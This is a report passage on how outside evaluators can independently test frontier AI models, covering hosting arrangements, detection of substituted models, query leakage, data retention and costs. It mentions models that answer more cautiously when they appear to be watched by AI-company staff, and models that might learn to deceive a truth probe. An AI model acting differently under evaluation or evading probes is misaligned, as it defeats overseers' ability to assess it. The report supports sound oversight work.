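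The arrangement resembles financial auditing, but with fewer rules. At listed American companies, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor. The law also requires the lead audit partner to rotate off the account after five years, and bars the audit firm from selling the client many kinds of consulting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess an AI company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then give them a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but her criticism would apply to any two-page agreement that left these terms open.

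Anthropic has already chosen Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator to embed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. A developer that both picks and pays an evaluator can replace it after an unfavorable report without giving a reason. A fixed term would reduce this risk even if the developer still paid.

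Working on site may also weaken an evaluator's independence, even if the company applies no pressure. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have desks at a company and go drinking with its staff find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Rotating evaluators would preserve that access while limiting how close they get to the staff, although each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

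A government could instead choose the assessors or do the work itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but would not let it block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The framework assumes that a new industry of private assessors will do part of the work. The institute argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Government-run assessment would remove the commercial relationship between developer and assessor, but the government would still have an interest in the result.

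### How a host could serve a different model

Even an independent, well-chosen evaluator can examine the wrong model. The developer's software routes each request to a machine, so the developer can recognise her account and send her requests to another checkpoint, or to the usual model with extra instructions to be careful. It could also save money by serving a compressed version with less precise weights. To make the substitution harder to detect, it could switch models only when a prompt looks like a safety test.

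Something similar happened in public in April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. That version, which was tuned for conversation and whose weights Meta had not released, came second. The downloadable version later placed around 32nd. Meta had described its entry as experimental, but many readers took the ranking to apply to the released model.

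A developer can also serve the wrong set-up by accident. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a routing error had sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of requests to that model. An evaluator working that day could have tested a system that most customers weren't using.

### Detecting a substitute from its outputs

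Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a statistical test. The evaluator collects answers x from a reference copy of the model and answers y to the same prompts from the service. She chooses a function k that measures how alike two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where they have the same character. She then estimates the maximum mean discrepancy:

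MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are separate answers from the reference, and y and y′ are separate answers from the service. If the reference and the service produce the same mix of answers, the terms cancel and the result is zero. If the service runs a different model, its answers tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the reference's, so the result is positive. With about 10 answers per prompt, the test's median detection rate across kinds of alteration was 77.4%.

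Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers with a different distribution from that of Meta's published weights. A model's name is therefore not a reliable indication of what a server is running. The result does not show that these companies deceived anyone, since some may have compressed the model or made a mistake in setting it up.

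An evaluator of a closed model has no reference copy to check it against. She could open an ordinary customer account under another name and compare its answers with those from her evaluator account. This works only if the model has been released and the two accounts are supposed to reach the same system. If she has asked for a version with fewer safeguards, the answers should differ, and she cannot tell from the comparison whether the missing safeguards are the only reason.

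A determined host can also defeat tests that rely on text. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several such tests against hosts that served a compressed model, sent only some requests to a substitute, or recognised the test questions, and the tests often failed to detect the change. Log-probabilities were more informative, but many services do not provide them, and small differences between machines can alter them even when the model is the same.

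*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) reduces the effect of this variation by averaging the log-probabilities of a single output token over repeated requests. The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. An evaluator could run this check every day to see whether the host had switched models during her work, but it would not show whether the host had given her the right model on the first day.

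Access to internals makes stronger tests possible and cheating harder to hide, as with the simulated developer that passed off the answer to a different input. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong and colleagues have the host save a short fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Someone who holds the weights then reruns the text and checks whether the fingerprint matches. In their experiments, this check caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

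The checker needs a trusted copy of the weights, so this method would give a government institute a useful role even if evaluators worked on the developer's servers. The institute could rerun a random sample of the answers. If the host substitutes a share f of them and the institute checks m, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If the host substitutes 5% of the answers, 60 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. If it substitutes only one answer in 1,000, the institute needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The institute could save effort by checking the answers that matter most to the evaluator's conclusions, since a dishonest host would want to change those.

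### What attestation adds

Attestation lets the evaluator identify the model from a statement signed by the hardware instead of inferring it from the model's outputs. This requires the approved program in the enclave to hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the statement. Otherwise, the statement covers only the software, and the host could run the approved software with a different model.

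The evaluator also needs something to compare the hash with. If only the evaluation machine produces a signed statement, she knows that her model did not change during the test, but not whether customers or the company's own staff are using the same one. The developer would have to provide matching statements from a random sample of its other servers, which means running those servers in enclaves too. The statements should also cover the standing instructions, filters and routing software, because changing any of these can change the answers even when the weights stay the same.

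A developer may store the same model in different numerical formats for different chips, and each version has its own hash. The developer could publish a list of approved hashes, but someone would have to check that all the versions on it behave alike. The statistical tests would still be useful for that check, because the checker can have a reference version to compare the others against.

A hash cannot show whether the model behaves differently when it detects an evaluator. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models responded differently depending on who the user appeared to be, even when the tasks were the same. According to Krywko, the models gave somewhat more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for an AI company, although the effects were small on average. An evaluator can reduce this problem by keeping her identity out of her prompts, which is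 easier if the host does not add its own notes about the user.

### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain has already had trouble matching what evaluators examine with what people use. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers with British security clearance examined the source code of its telecoms equipment. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official oversaw the work, and auditors from Ernst & Young checked every year whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters and found no major problem.

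Although Huawei paid for the centre, the board said in 2018 that it could give only limited assurance about the security of the company's equipment, and in 2019 it reported further serious faults in Huawei's engineering. This is some evidence that evaluators can publish bad news about a company that funds them if a government supervises them and someone else checks their independence.

The matching problem was harder to solve. Telephone networks run programs compiled from source code, not the source code itself. When the centre's engineers compiled the code they had examined, they could not reliably reproduce the programs that Huawei had supplied to British networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly. So the engineers could find a flaw in the code, but they could not be sure that the equipment contained the same flaw, or that it contained no others. British officials blamed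 the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had caused them.

Part of this problem is easier for AI models. Weights are data, so a hash can show within minutes whether two copies are identical, if both sides use the same format. But the software that serves the weights raises the same problem as Huawei's code. If a developer could not reproduce its own builds, an evaluator could not be sure that the code it inspected was the code in use, even if the developer had nothing to hide.

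### What another host would change

Moving the model to a government institute or a neutral facility would take several powers away from the developer, but none completely:

| The developer's power | What an outside host changes | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Turning away a critical evaluator | The host decides whom to admit | Demand a list of approved evaluators in the contract |
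| Ruling out questions | The evaluator can run any test the host permits | Withhold training data, logs and interviews |
| Ending the work early | The copy runs until an agreed date | Refuse to send the next model |
| Cutting the report | The host can set the rules for publication | Claim that the report reveals trade secrets |
| Serving a substitute during the test | The developer no longer handles the requests | Hand over a different version at the start |

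A neutral host's main advantage is that it can set standard terms. Today, an evaluator negotiates alone with a developer whose cooperation she needs for her next project. A neutral facility could offer every evaluator the same contract, with a fixed term and redaction procedure, and the developer would have to accept it before any evaluator had found anything. A government institute could do the same, but it might suppress findings for its own reasons. That concern prompted Senator Budd's letter about CAISI.

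An outside host would not have replaced the investigators' visits to OpenAI. They worked mainly from records of what the agents had done and from interviews with nine researchers, and a copy of the weights contains neither. An outside host could have let them query the prototype, but only if it already had a copy. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a rule requiring developers to share models before release would not have covered it.

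Without the legal power to request others, an outside host can examine only the models it receives. To close that gap, a law would have to cover models that a company uses or tests internally. It could require developers to register a hash of each such model above a certain size and let inspectors compare the register with the machines in the data centre. Inspectors could then ask for a model that the developer had not offered.

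## Who sees the evaluator's queries

A developer that wants to substitute a better-behaved model during a test first has to recognise the test, and the easiest way is to read the evaluator's queries. Even an honest developer can learn things from the queries that spoil later tests. They may contain questions that end up in the next model's training data, an unpublished method, or hazardous material, such as the classified details a government tester would have to supply. The developer can also infer which weakness the evaluator suspects. If she sends 40 versions of a question about hiding money from auditors, the developer can correct the model's answers to that question while leaving the model just as willing to deceive people about other things.

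### What a request for internals gives away

In an example from *NNsight and NDIF*, a researcher prompts Llama 3.1 8B with "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The prompt reveals almost nothing, but the request must also include the whole discovery, which is the layer and the neurons (394, 5490 and 8929). Anyone who reads the request can repeat the experiment without searching for the neurons.

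Training the truth probe from earlier sections on the developer's machine reveals more to the developer, because the evaluator uploads her labelled sentences and code that names layer 40. The developer could use these to build its own copy of the probe and reward the model for answers that the probe marks as honest. The model might become more honest or learn to lie in a way the probe misses, and the evaluator could not tell which from the probe's scores.

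An evaluator could hide her method from the host by downloading activations from many layers and analysing them at home. But the limits on outgoing data that protect the weights also prevent large downloads, so she has to do her analysis on the host's machine. Unless that machine is an enclave, the host can read her analysis, so protecting the weights better makes it harder for her to keep her method secret.

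### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the questions later used to test it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, checked 31 open models for it using two public sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. They compared how well each model predicted the original wording and a paraphrase, since a model that does much better on the original has probably seen it.

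About half of the models appeared to have trained on the two benchmarks' training problems. Developers are allowed to use those problems, but many did not disclose that they had. The evidence that models had trained on the test problems was weaker. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly predicted every sampled five-token sequence in 25 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. These problems were already on the internet, so the study shows how easily test material gets into training, but not that developers take it from evaluators' queries.

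*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that researchers in 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks in total. They used services whose terms allowed training on conversations, so OpenAI could have trained on these items, but nobody outside the company knows how many it used.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2026) measured how much scores rise when a model's training data includes the test problems. The researchers trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test problems and solutions. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped to the maximum at about 100. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised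 the solutions without getting better at maths.

A stray log that appears once in a training run would therefore probably have little effect on a maths score, and an evaluator could check by rewording her questions. However, the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters, and larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. Even a single copy made almost all the models predict the test text better than the researchers estimated they could after any amount of clean training, so an evaluator with access to log-probabilities might detect a leak before it affected the scores.

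Safety tests are easier to spoil than maths tests. A log of maths queries contains the questions but not the solutions. In a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the right answer is nearly always to refuse, so a developer needs only the prompts to train a model to pass. It could also train on thousands of variations of each prompt, and rewording the questions would then no longer expose the leak. Neither study tested deliberate training of this kind.

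### FrontierMath

In the best-documented case of a developer holding an outside evaluator's questions, the developer had paid for them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced a set of very hard maths problems called FrontierMath in November 2024. In early 2025, Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. The exception was a set of 50, still in preparation, for which OpenAI would get the problems but not the solutions.

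Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI needed the company's permission to disclose it and received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, most contributors probably expected the questions and answers to stay fully private. In the comments on the post, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them.

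Later results show no sign that OpenAI broke the agreement, but they could not have revealed a moderate leak. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the three easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the 53 whose solutions were held out. The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few held-out problems, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 percentage points, so the score on the problems with shared solutions could still be considerably inflated.

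On FrontierMath's hardest tier, where Epoch AI keeps some problems from OpenAI entirely, the difference goes the other way. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it could not. This may be simply because the hidden problems are easier.

An evaluator could run a cleaner trial by randomly splitting new questions into two equal groups. She would send one group through the developer's ordinary interface and keep the other for an enclave, then compare the scores of the developer's next model on the two groups. If the model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, she would need roughly 1,570 questions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point inflation in its score on the group sent through the interface.

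Using a different host would not have kept the FrontierMath problems from OpenAI, which had them under a contract. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because few people can check a secret test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

### Who can read what

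An evaluator's secrets include her code and results as well as her prompts, and the hosts differ on all three:

| Arrangement | Prompts | Code | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hosting | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Government hosting | Institute, including its guests' prompts | Institute | Institute, and the developer if the institute shares them |
| Neutral hosting | Facility's staff | Facility's staff | Facility's staff, and the developer if the contract says so |
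| Secure hardware | Evaluator only | Both parties, except for parts they agree to hide | Whoever the parties choose in advance |

The last row applies only if the enclave stays secure and both parties can check its software, conditions that were not fully met in the pilot with Gemini.

Results can help a developer even if it never sees the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), cited by Trask and colleagues, describes a developer that tried 27 private versions of its model on the ranking site Chatbot Arena and published the one with the highest score. A host can make this harder by limiting how many versions it will score.

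Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method, could protect the prompts without a trusted host or an enclave. The evaluator's and developer's machines compute the model's answer together by exchanging encrypted numbers. Neither party sees the other's data, though the evaluator has to know the model's architecture. Rajore and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 7B, a small model. Each test item took 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine and 0.054 seconds in an enclave, and the two machines exchanged about 199 terabytes of data for 5,153 items. Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, but it looks far too high for a frontier model.

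An evaluator at a shared facility may also worry about other users, some of whom could work for rival evaluators or the developer. NDIF keeps users' experiments separate, but its staff can still see them, and the results stay on its server until the user's software retrieves them.

Sharing can also leak information through timing. Serving software often saves its work on the opening of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. Another user could guess how a test prompt begins, send that opening, and infer from an unusually fast reply that somebody had sent it before. The facility can prevent this by keeping each user's saved work separate, though this slows the service somewhat.

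### Promises not to keep queries

Evaluators who work on a developer's servers mostly rely on a promise not to keep their test data, like the one in the EU Code. Business customers have more experience with such promises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* describes terms under which the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or responses after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. OpenAI's documentation for programmers mentions rare exceptions for image and file inputs, and some functions may still store data even when zero retention is on.

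A developer can also change its data retention terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for at least 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, this overrode existing zero-retention agreements, and customers could not opt out. Anthropic said it would not train new models on the data, but an evaluator who had relied on such an agreement would have had to accept the logging or stop testing those models.

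Customers objected, and Anthropic announced an alternative that stores the logs in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. *AI Data Privacy*, a customer guide from the cloud company DigitalOcean, still lists the 30-day rule as mandatory for Fable 5.2, the newest version.

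Even a promise that the developer keeps may cover less than an evaluator needs. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask about metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts. An evaluator of internals should add activations, submitted code and trained probes to that list, because a promise about "prompts and responses" might cover none of them.

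### What the host misses if it cannot look

Developers have a good reason to want to see queries. OpenAI says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. For example, someone who stole an evaluator's login could request a cyberattack in harmless-looking pieces, one per session. A host that cannot read users' code may also miss a program that steals weights, and it cannot tell from traffic alone whether a user close to the download cap is a thief or an evaluator running a large experiment.

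Reading prompts is less useful for detecting misuse of an evaluator's account than of a customer's. An evaluator who tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons sends the same prompts that a misuse filter is designed to catch. The filter would flag her whole test, and a thief using her login would look much the same. The host could better tell them apart by checking whether the requests match the dates, volume and location she agreed to, which doesn't require reading the prompts.

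### Ways to share less

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's compromise, a system called Private Safety Processing. Software reads the queries, looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions, and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Customers can keep their data on their own infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys they control.

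Even a warning signal reveals a little about an evaluator's work, since a warning about biological weapons gives away the subject of her test. The evaluator and the developer could agree to ignore warnings on that subject, but someone who stole her login could then misuse the model in that area undetected. A simple trial of how much the warnings reveal would give the developer's staff only the warnings from 20 evaluations and ask them what each one was testing.

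Anthropic's alternative leaves the full logs with the customer, so an evaluator who stole something would hold the evidence against herself. An independent third party could instead store the logs in encrypted form and open them only when the host presented a kind of evidence that both sides had agreed on in advance. The host would lose time in an emergency, and the evaluator would have one more organisation to trust. The organisers of a drill could measure the delay by having someone with a genuine login start a mock attack without warning, then timing how long the host took to get the right log and close the account.

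The developer could also review the evaluator's code but not her data. Beers and Toner (2025) report in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that OpenMined's 2024 pilot worked this way, with Anthropic able to read the UK institute's evaluation code but not its biology questions. This works well for ordinary question-and-answer tests, whose code reveals little, but in work on internals, reading the code often reveals the evaluator's method.

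An evaluator could keep part of her method secret by putting it in an encrypted data file. Her code would contain only the instruction "add vector v at layer n", and the file would supply v and n. The reviewer would know she was steering the model but not in which direction, and the enclave could check that n was in the range the developer had approved. To test such a review, organisers could mix legitimate programs with ones written to smuggle out a decoy file. They would count how many of the smuggling programs the reviewers caught and ask the reviewers to guess what each legitimate program was for.

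Code review also gives the developer a veto. Beers and Toner point out that in OpenMined's projects up to that time, the model's owner could refuse any question. They suggest legislation to require owners to accept important research they would rather decline.

Automatic checks on the type and size of outputs reveal the least about the evaluator's work. They can stop bulk theft of the weights, but a recipe for a toxin takes up only a few kilobytes and would pass as an ordinary answer. The host could release only scores, but then the evaluator could not read the answers and notice if her scoring was wrong. The decoy files from the code-review trial would also test these checks.

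With delayed disclosure, the evaluator would give the host a hash of her complete log on the day of the test and the log itself a year later. The host could then use the hash to check whether she had changed the log. She could use her questions for a year before the host saw them, and the host would eventually learn whether anyone had misused her access, though far too late to stop an attack. Organisers could test whether the host detects misuse by planting examples in some of the logs and checking whether it finds them after the year. The arrangement suits a benchmark that its makers already plan to retire, but not a classified test, whose questions may have to stay secret for decades.

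## Who pays, and whether an outside host can keep up

An institute or neutral facility that runs a closed model has to pay for chips, engineers to adapt the model to those chips, security, staff to help evaluators, and lawyers. A developer already employs most of these people, and it can use the chips to serve customers when no evaluator needs them. An outside host has neither advantage, and it has to finish setting up before the developer replaces the model.

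### Chips for one model

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 15 chips. These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the host would need two servers. Their 16 chips have 2,256 gigabytes in total, which leaves 256 for everything else, including users' text, activations and the evaluators' tools.

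Running both servers all year takes 16 × 24 × 365 = 140,160 chip-hours. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, the price list for reserving AI chips in Amazon's cloud, gave a rate of $5.97 per H200 per hour. The annual rent is then

140,160 × $5.97 ≈ $837,000

CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, listed an eight-chip H200 server at $50.44 an hour in its *Instance Pricing* in December 2025. At that price the two servers would cost about $884,000 a year.

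If the developer serves the model to customers at one byte per weight, a single H200 server can hold it and the rent halves. If the developer uses two bytes, the host could halve the rent only by testing a compressed version that customers don't use. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, can hold the full model, so the host wouldn't have to split it between two machines. At AWS's price of $112.32 an hour, that server costs about $984,000 a year.

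Fine-tuning can cost much more. Training every weight in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the software also stores gradients and running averages. That requires at least 114 H200s, or 15 servers, which would cost about $241,000 to rent for two weeks. Most hosts would probably let evaluators train only a small set of added weights, which takes far less memory.

These prices also change. In a March 2025 example on AWS's page, an eight-chip H100 server in Ohio cost $31.46 an hour. By August 2026 the same server cost $41.53, an increase of 32%. A host with a fixed grant would have had to cut its hours by about a quarter. It might not have found chips at all, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent in April 2026.

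### More developers, new versions and idle hours

The rent grows with the number of models the host keeps in memory. The table continues the example, assuming that every model is the same size:

| What the host keeps loaded | Annual rent |
|---|---|
| One model from one developer | $0.84 million |
| One model from each of four developers | $3.3 million |
| The same, with four new versions a year from each developer and four weeks' overlap between old and new | $4.4 million |
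| Every version from those developers for a year after it arrives | $13.4 million |

Few evaluators would need the last arrangement. The host could keep older versions on encrypted disks, which cost very little, and rent chips when someone asks for an older version.

Idle time matters more, because the two servers cost $95.52 an hour whether or not anyone uses them. Each hour of actual use costs $382 if evaluators use them 25% of the time, and $955 if they use them 10% of the time. Demand would probably be uneven, with a rush before each release and quiet weeks afterwards. A developer can use idle chips to serve customers, but it loses some of that advantage if it protects the weights by keeping a separate, isolated machine for evaluators.

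Sharing the servers is the best way to reduce idle time. If one researcher reserves both servers for a day, at a cost of $2,292, and runs 50 30-second experiments, each experiment costs about $46. The model runs for only 25 minutes, and she spends the rest of the day writing code and reading results. If 20 such researchers share the loaded model through a queue, as NDIF's users do, their 1,000 experiments take a little over eight hours and cost about $2.29 each.

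The saving depends on the host safely running many people's experiments on one copy of the model. If it lets them run arbitrary code, as Anthropic's Garçon does, each user needs her own copy, and 20 users would need 40 servers in this example. Running arbitrary code helps an evaluator try methods the host hasn't listed, but it also makes her experiments far more expensive unless the host can isolate her code some other way.

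Secrecy has a similar cost. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, the two parties start an enclave for one evaluation and shut it down afterwards, so nobody else can share the loaded model. Two weeks on two H200 servers would cost about $32,000, plus the cost of the extra time needed because the enclave runs more slowly. The party that launches and pays for the enclave can also switch it off. An evaluator who wants that power might consider $32,000 reasonable, but she would have to pay it for every model she tests.

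### What existing hosts have to spend

In 2024 NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a record of the award, shows that the grant runs for four years, to April 2028. By August 2025 the government had committed $6.2 million, up from $1.6 million at the start. The $9 million averages $2.25 million a year, which has to cover software development and a national training programme as well as the service.

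NDIF can operate on this funding because other grants paid for its computers. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, built the DeltaAI cluster with nearly $30 million in NSF awards, and NDIF also uses H200 servers on NCSA's Delta system. Renting the two servers in the example would take up 37% of NDIF's average annual grant. A neutral host of closed weights would have to pay this cost because it would need its own machines.

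The UK AI Security Institute is much richer. DSIT, the British science ministry, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million, which would add £30 million a year if spread over four years. Two H200 servers would cost roughly 1% of the institute's planned budget, and the four-developer arrangement with overlaps would cost about 5%.

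The British government has also promised the institute priority access to Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. The model in the example would fit on about 24 of them. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to stop the institute from hosting a model, although the institute would need to separate those chips from the rest of the research machine.

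Skilled people are scarcer. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluators, including government institutes, had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff, while METR had between 21 and 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. CAISI had far fewer resources than the UK institute. Ten engineers, at an assumed $400,000 each including overheads, would cost a facility about as much as the chips for four developers' models.

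The price of security is hard to find. AWS charges about 4% more for Nvidia's B200 and B300 servers in GovCloud, its region for American government work, than in its ordinary American regions. That premium pays for a more restricted data centre, but not for defences that could stop a foreign government's best hackers. Renting from AWS would also put the weights on machines owned by Amazon, which builds its own models and has invested heavily in Anthropic. To reassure Anthropic's rivals, a facility might have to buy its own servers and run its own building.

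A shared host could reduce the cost of legal work. If five evaluators each negotiate with four developers, they need 20 contracts, but they would need only nine if each party signed standard terms with one facility. The saving would be larger for small evaluators, who have no lawyers of their own.

Developers already help pay for outside work through credits for their models. The Treasury's announcement includes up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new government laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. METR also used donated credits in its inquiry at OpenAI. Credits help evaluators who use a model in their analysis, but they pay only for time on the company's own servers, not for chips elsewhere. They probably cost the company less than their face value. The new laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but the government will now depend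 on gifts from two companies whose models the institute tests.

### Software that only the developer has

A host needs more than the weights to run a frontier model as customers use it. The developer's serving software divides the model among chips, groups users' requests, rounds numbers and reuses earlier computation. A host can either install this software or convert the model to run on an open-source program such as vLLM.

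Installing the developer's software keeps the model closest to the one customers use. But the developer has to package the software, explain it and keep sending updates. The software may also depend on particular hardware. Google and Anthropic run models on Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's, and Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips. A neutral host might need different machines for different developers, so it could not move idle chips from one developer's model to another's. A developer that wanted to obstruct the host could answer the host's engineers slowly.

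Conversion gives the host more control, but the converted model may behave differently, partly because of rounding. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no number between 256 and 258. If a chip starts at 256 and adds 1 twice, rounding each time, it stays at 256, but if it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Real chips use more precise formats for long sums, but splitting a model across a different number of chips still changes the order of addition and therefore the last digits. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, that can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

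These differences usually average out over thousands of answers. They matter more to an evaluator who wants to reproduce one alarming reply or has set a probe's threshold very precisely. Larger errors can come from the wrong prompt format or a missing instruction. The developer could supply reference log-probabilities for a few thousand prompts so the host could check its version before evaluators arrive, but the host would still depend on the developer for those values.

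Open serving software also lacks good access to internals. *NNsight and NDIF* describes vLLM and similar programs as offering only black-box access. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) notes that the standard vLLM package still does not support reading or changing attention and activations, and offers a plug-in that does. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), methods for reading and steering models with more than 10 billion parameters have been largely incompatible with realistic serving on several GPUs, and the example model has 100 times that many parameters.

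*OrigaMI* (2026) explains why the work is difficult. In one kind of steering, the software reads an activation at an early layer, compares it with a stored pattern and, if they match, makes the model refuse by adding a vector at a later layer. The server has to time the reading and the addition precisely within a single pass, while processing other users' requests. It also has to keep users' stored results separate. If one evaluator steers the model while it reads a prompt, the stored results include the effect of her change, so the server must not reuse them for someone else who sends the same prompt.

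Developers may solve part of this problem for their own reasons. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that serving systems increasingly use internal states to run faster. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, and the predictions improve if the small model can use the large one's activations. A company that exports activations for this purpose has already written some of the code an evaluator needs. This mainly lowers the cost of developer hosting, because an outside host benefits only if the company shares the code.

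### Can the host be ready in time?

If a model stays current for L days and the host takes s days to get it working, evaluators can use it for a fraction 1 − s/L of that time. With L = 90 and s = 45, the host loses half the time, and each useful day costs twice the normal rent. If set-up takes only five days, evaluators can use the model for 94% of the time it is current.

Ninety days is a plausible figure for the time between model releases. Anthropic had released Fable 5 by June 2026 and Fable 5.2 by the end of November. Testing before release allows even less time. A host that needed 45 days would miss the entire 30-day window in the American framework.

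Set-up time should vary a lot between versions. When a developer only trains an existing model further, the new weights have the same shape as the old ones, so the host can load them into its existing software and repeat its checks. A new architecture takes longer because it requires new engineering. The developer could shorten that delay by sending the host a dummy model early, with the right structure but random weights. Trask and colleagues include a similar step in their procedure, in which each party can give the other a mock version to write code against. The dummy would reveal the architecture, but it would be useless as a model if stolen.

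NDIF's record is only weak evidence of whether an outside host can keep up with new models. In April 2026 NDIF featured Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July 2024, as its largest model. But users can also load other open models on request, including training checkpoints, so featuring an old model doesn't show that the service is slow. NDIF also has no duty to test models before release. A better measure would be the number of days between a developer handing over a new model and the first successful steering experiment on it.

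A late evaluation can still be useful if the faults it finds persist in the next version. But Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the software around a model as well as the model itself. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They recommend combining occasional deep assessments with new reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring in between. An outside host could do the deep assessments, which need many experiments on a fixed version, but it would be ill-suited to monitoring a system that the developer changes every few days.

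### Who should pay the host?

Each source of money leaves somebody with influence over the host:

| Source | Who bears the cost | What influence it buys |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The company whose model is under examination | It can reward a lenient host or stop paying a strict one |
| Public budget | Taxpayers | Ministers can set priorities or cut the budget |
| Levy | All developers above some size, and partly their customers | Little for any one company, though the industry can lobby over the rate |
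| User fees | Evaluators and whoever funds them | The biggest users can shape the service |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors choose what to support and when to stop |

The developer creates the risk and earns the profit, so there is a good case for making it pay. It can also start paying at once, without waiting for a law. But the host may become reluctant to offend its customer. Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when competition for clients' contracts led to what they call "rubber stamping". A host that only runs the computers is less exposed to this pressure than an evaluator, because it doesn't write the report, but it could still side with the developer over what evaluators may do. Payment several years in advance would reduce the pressure.

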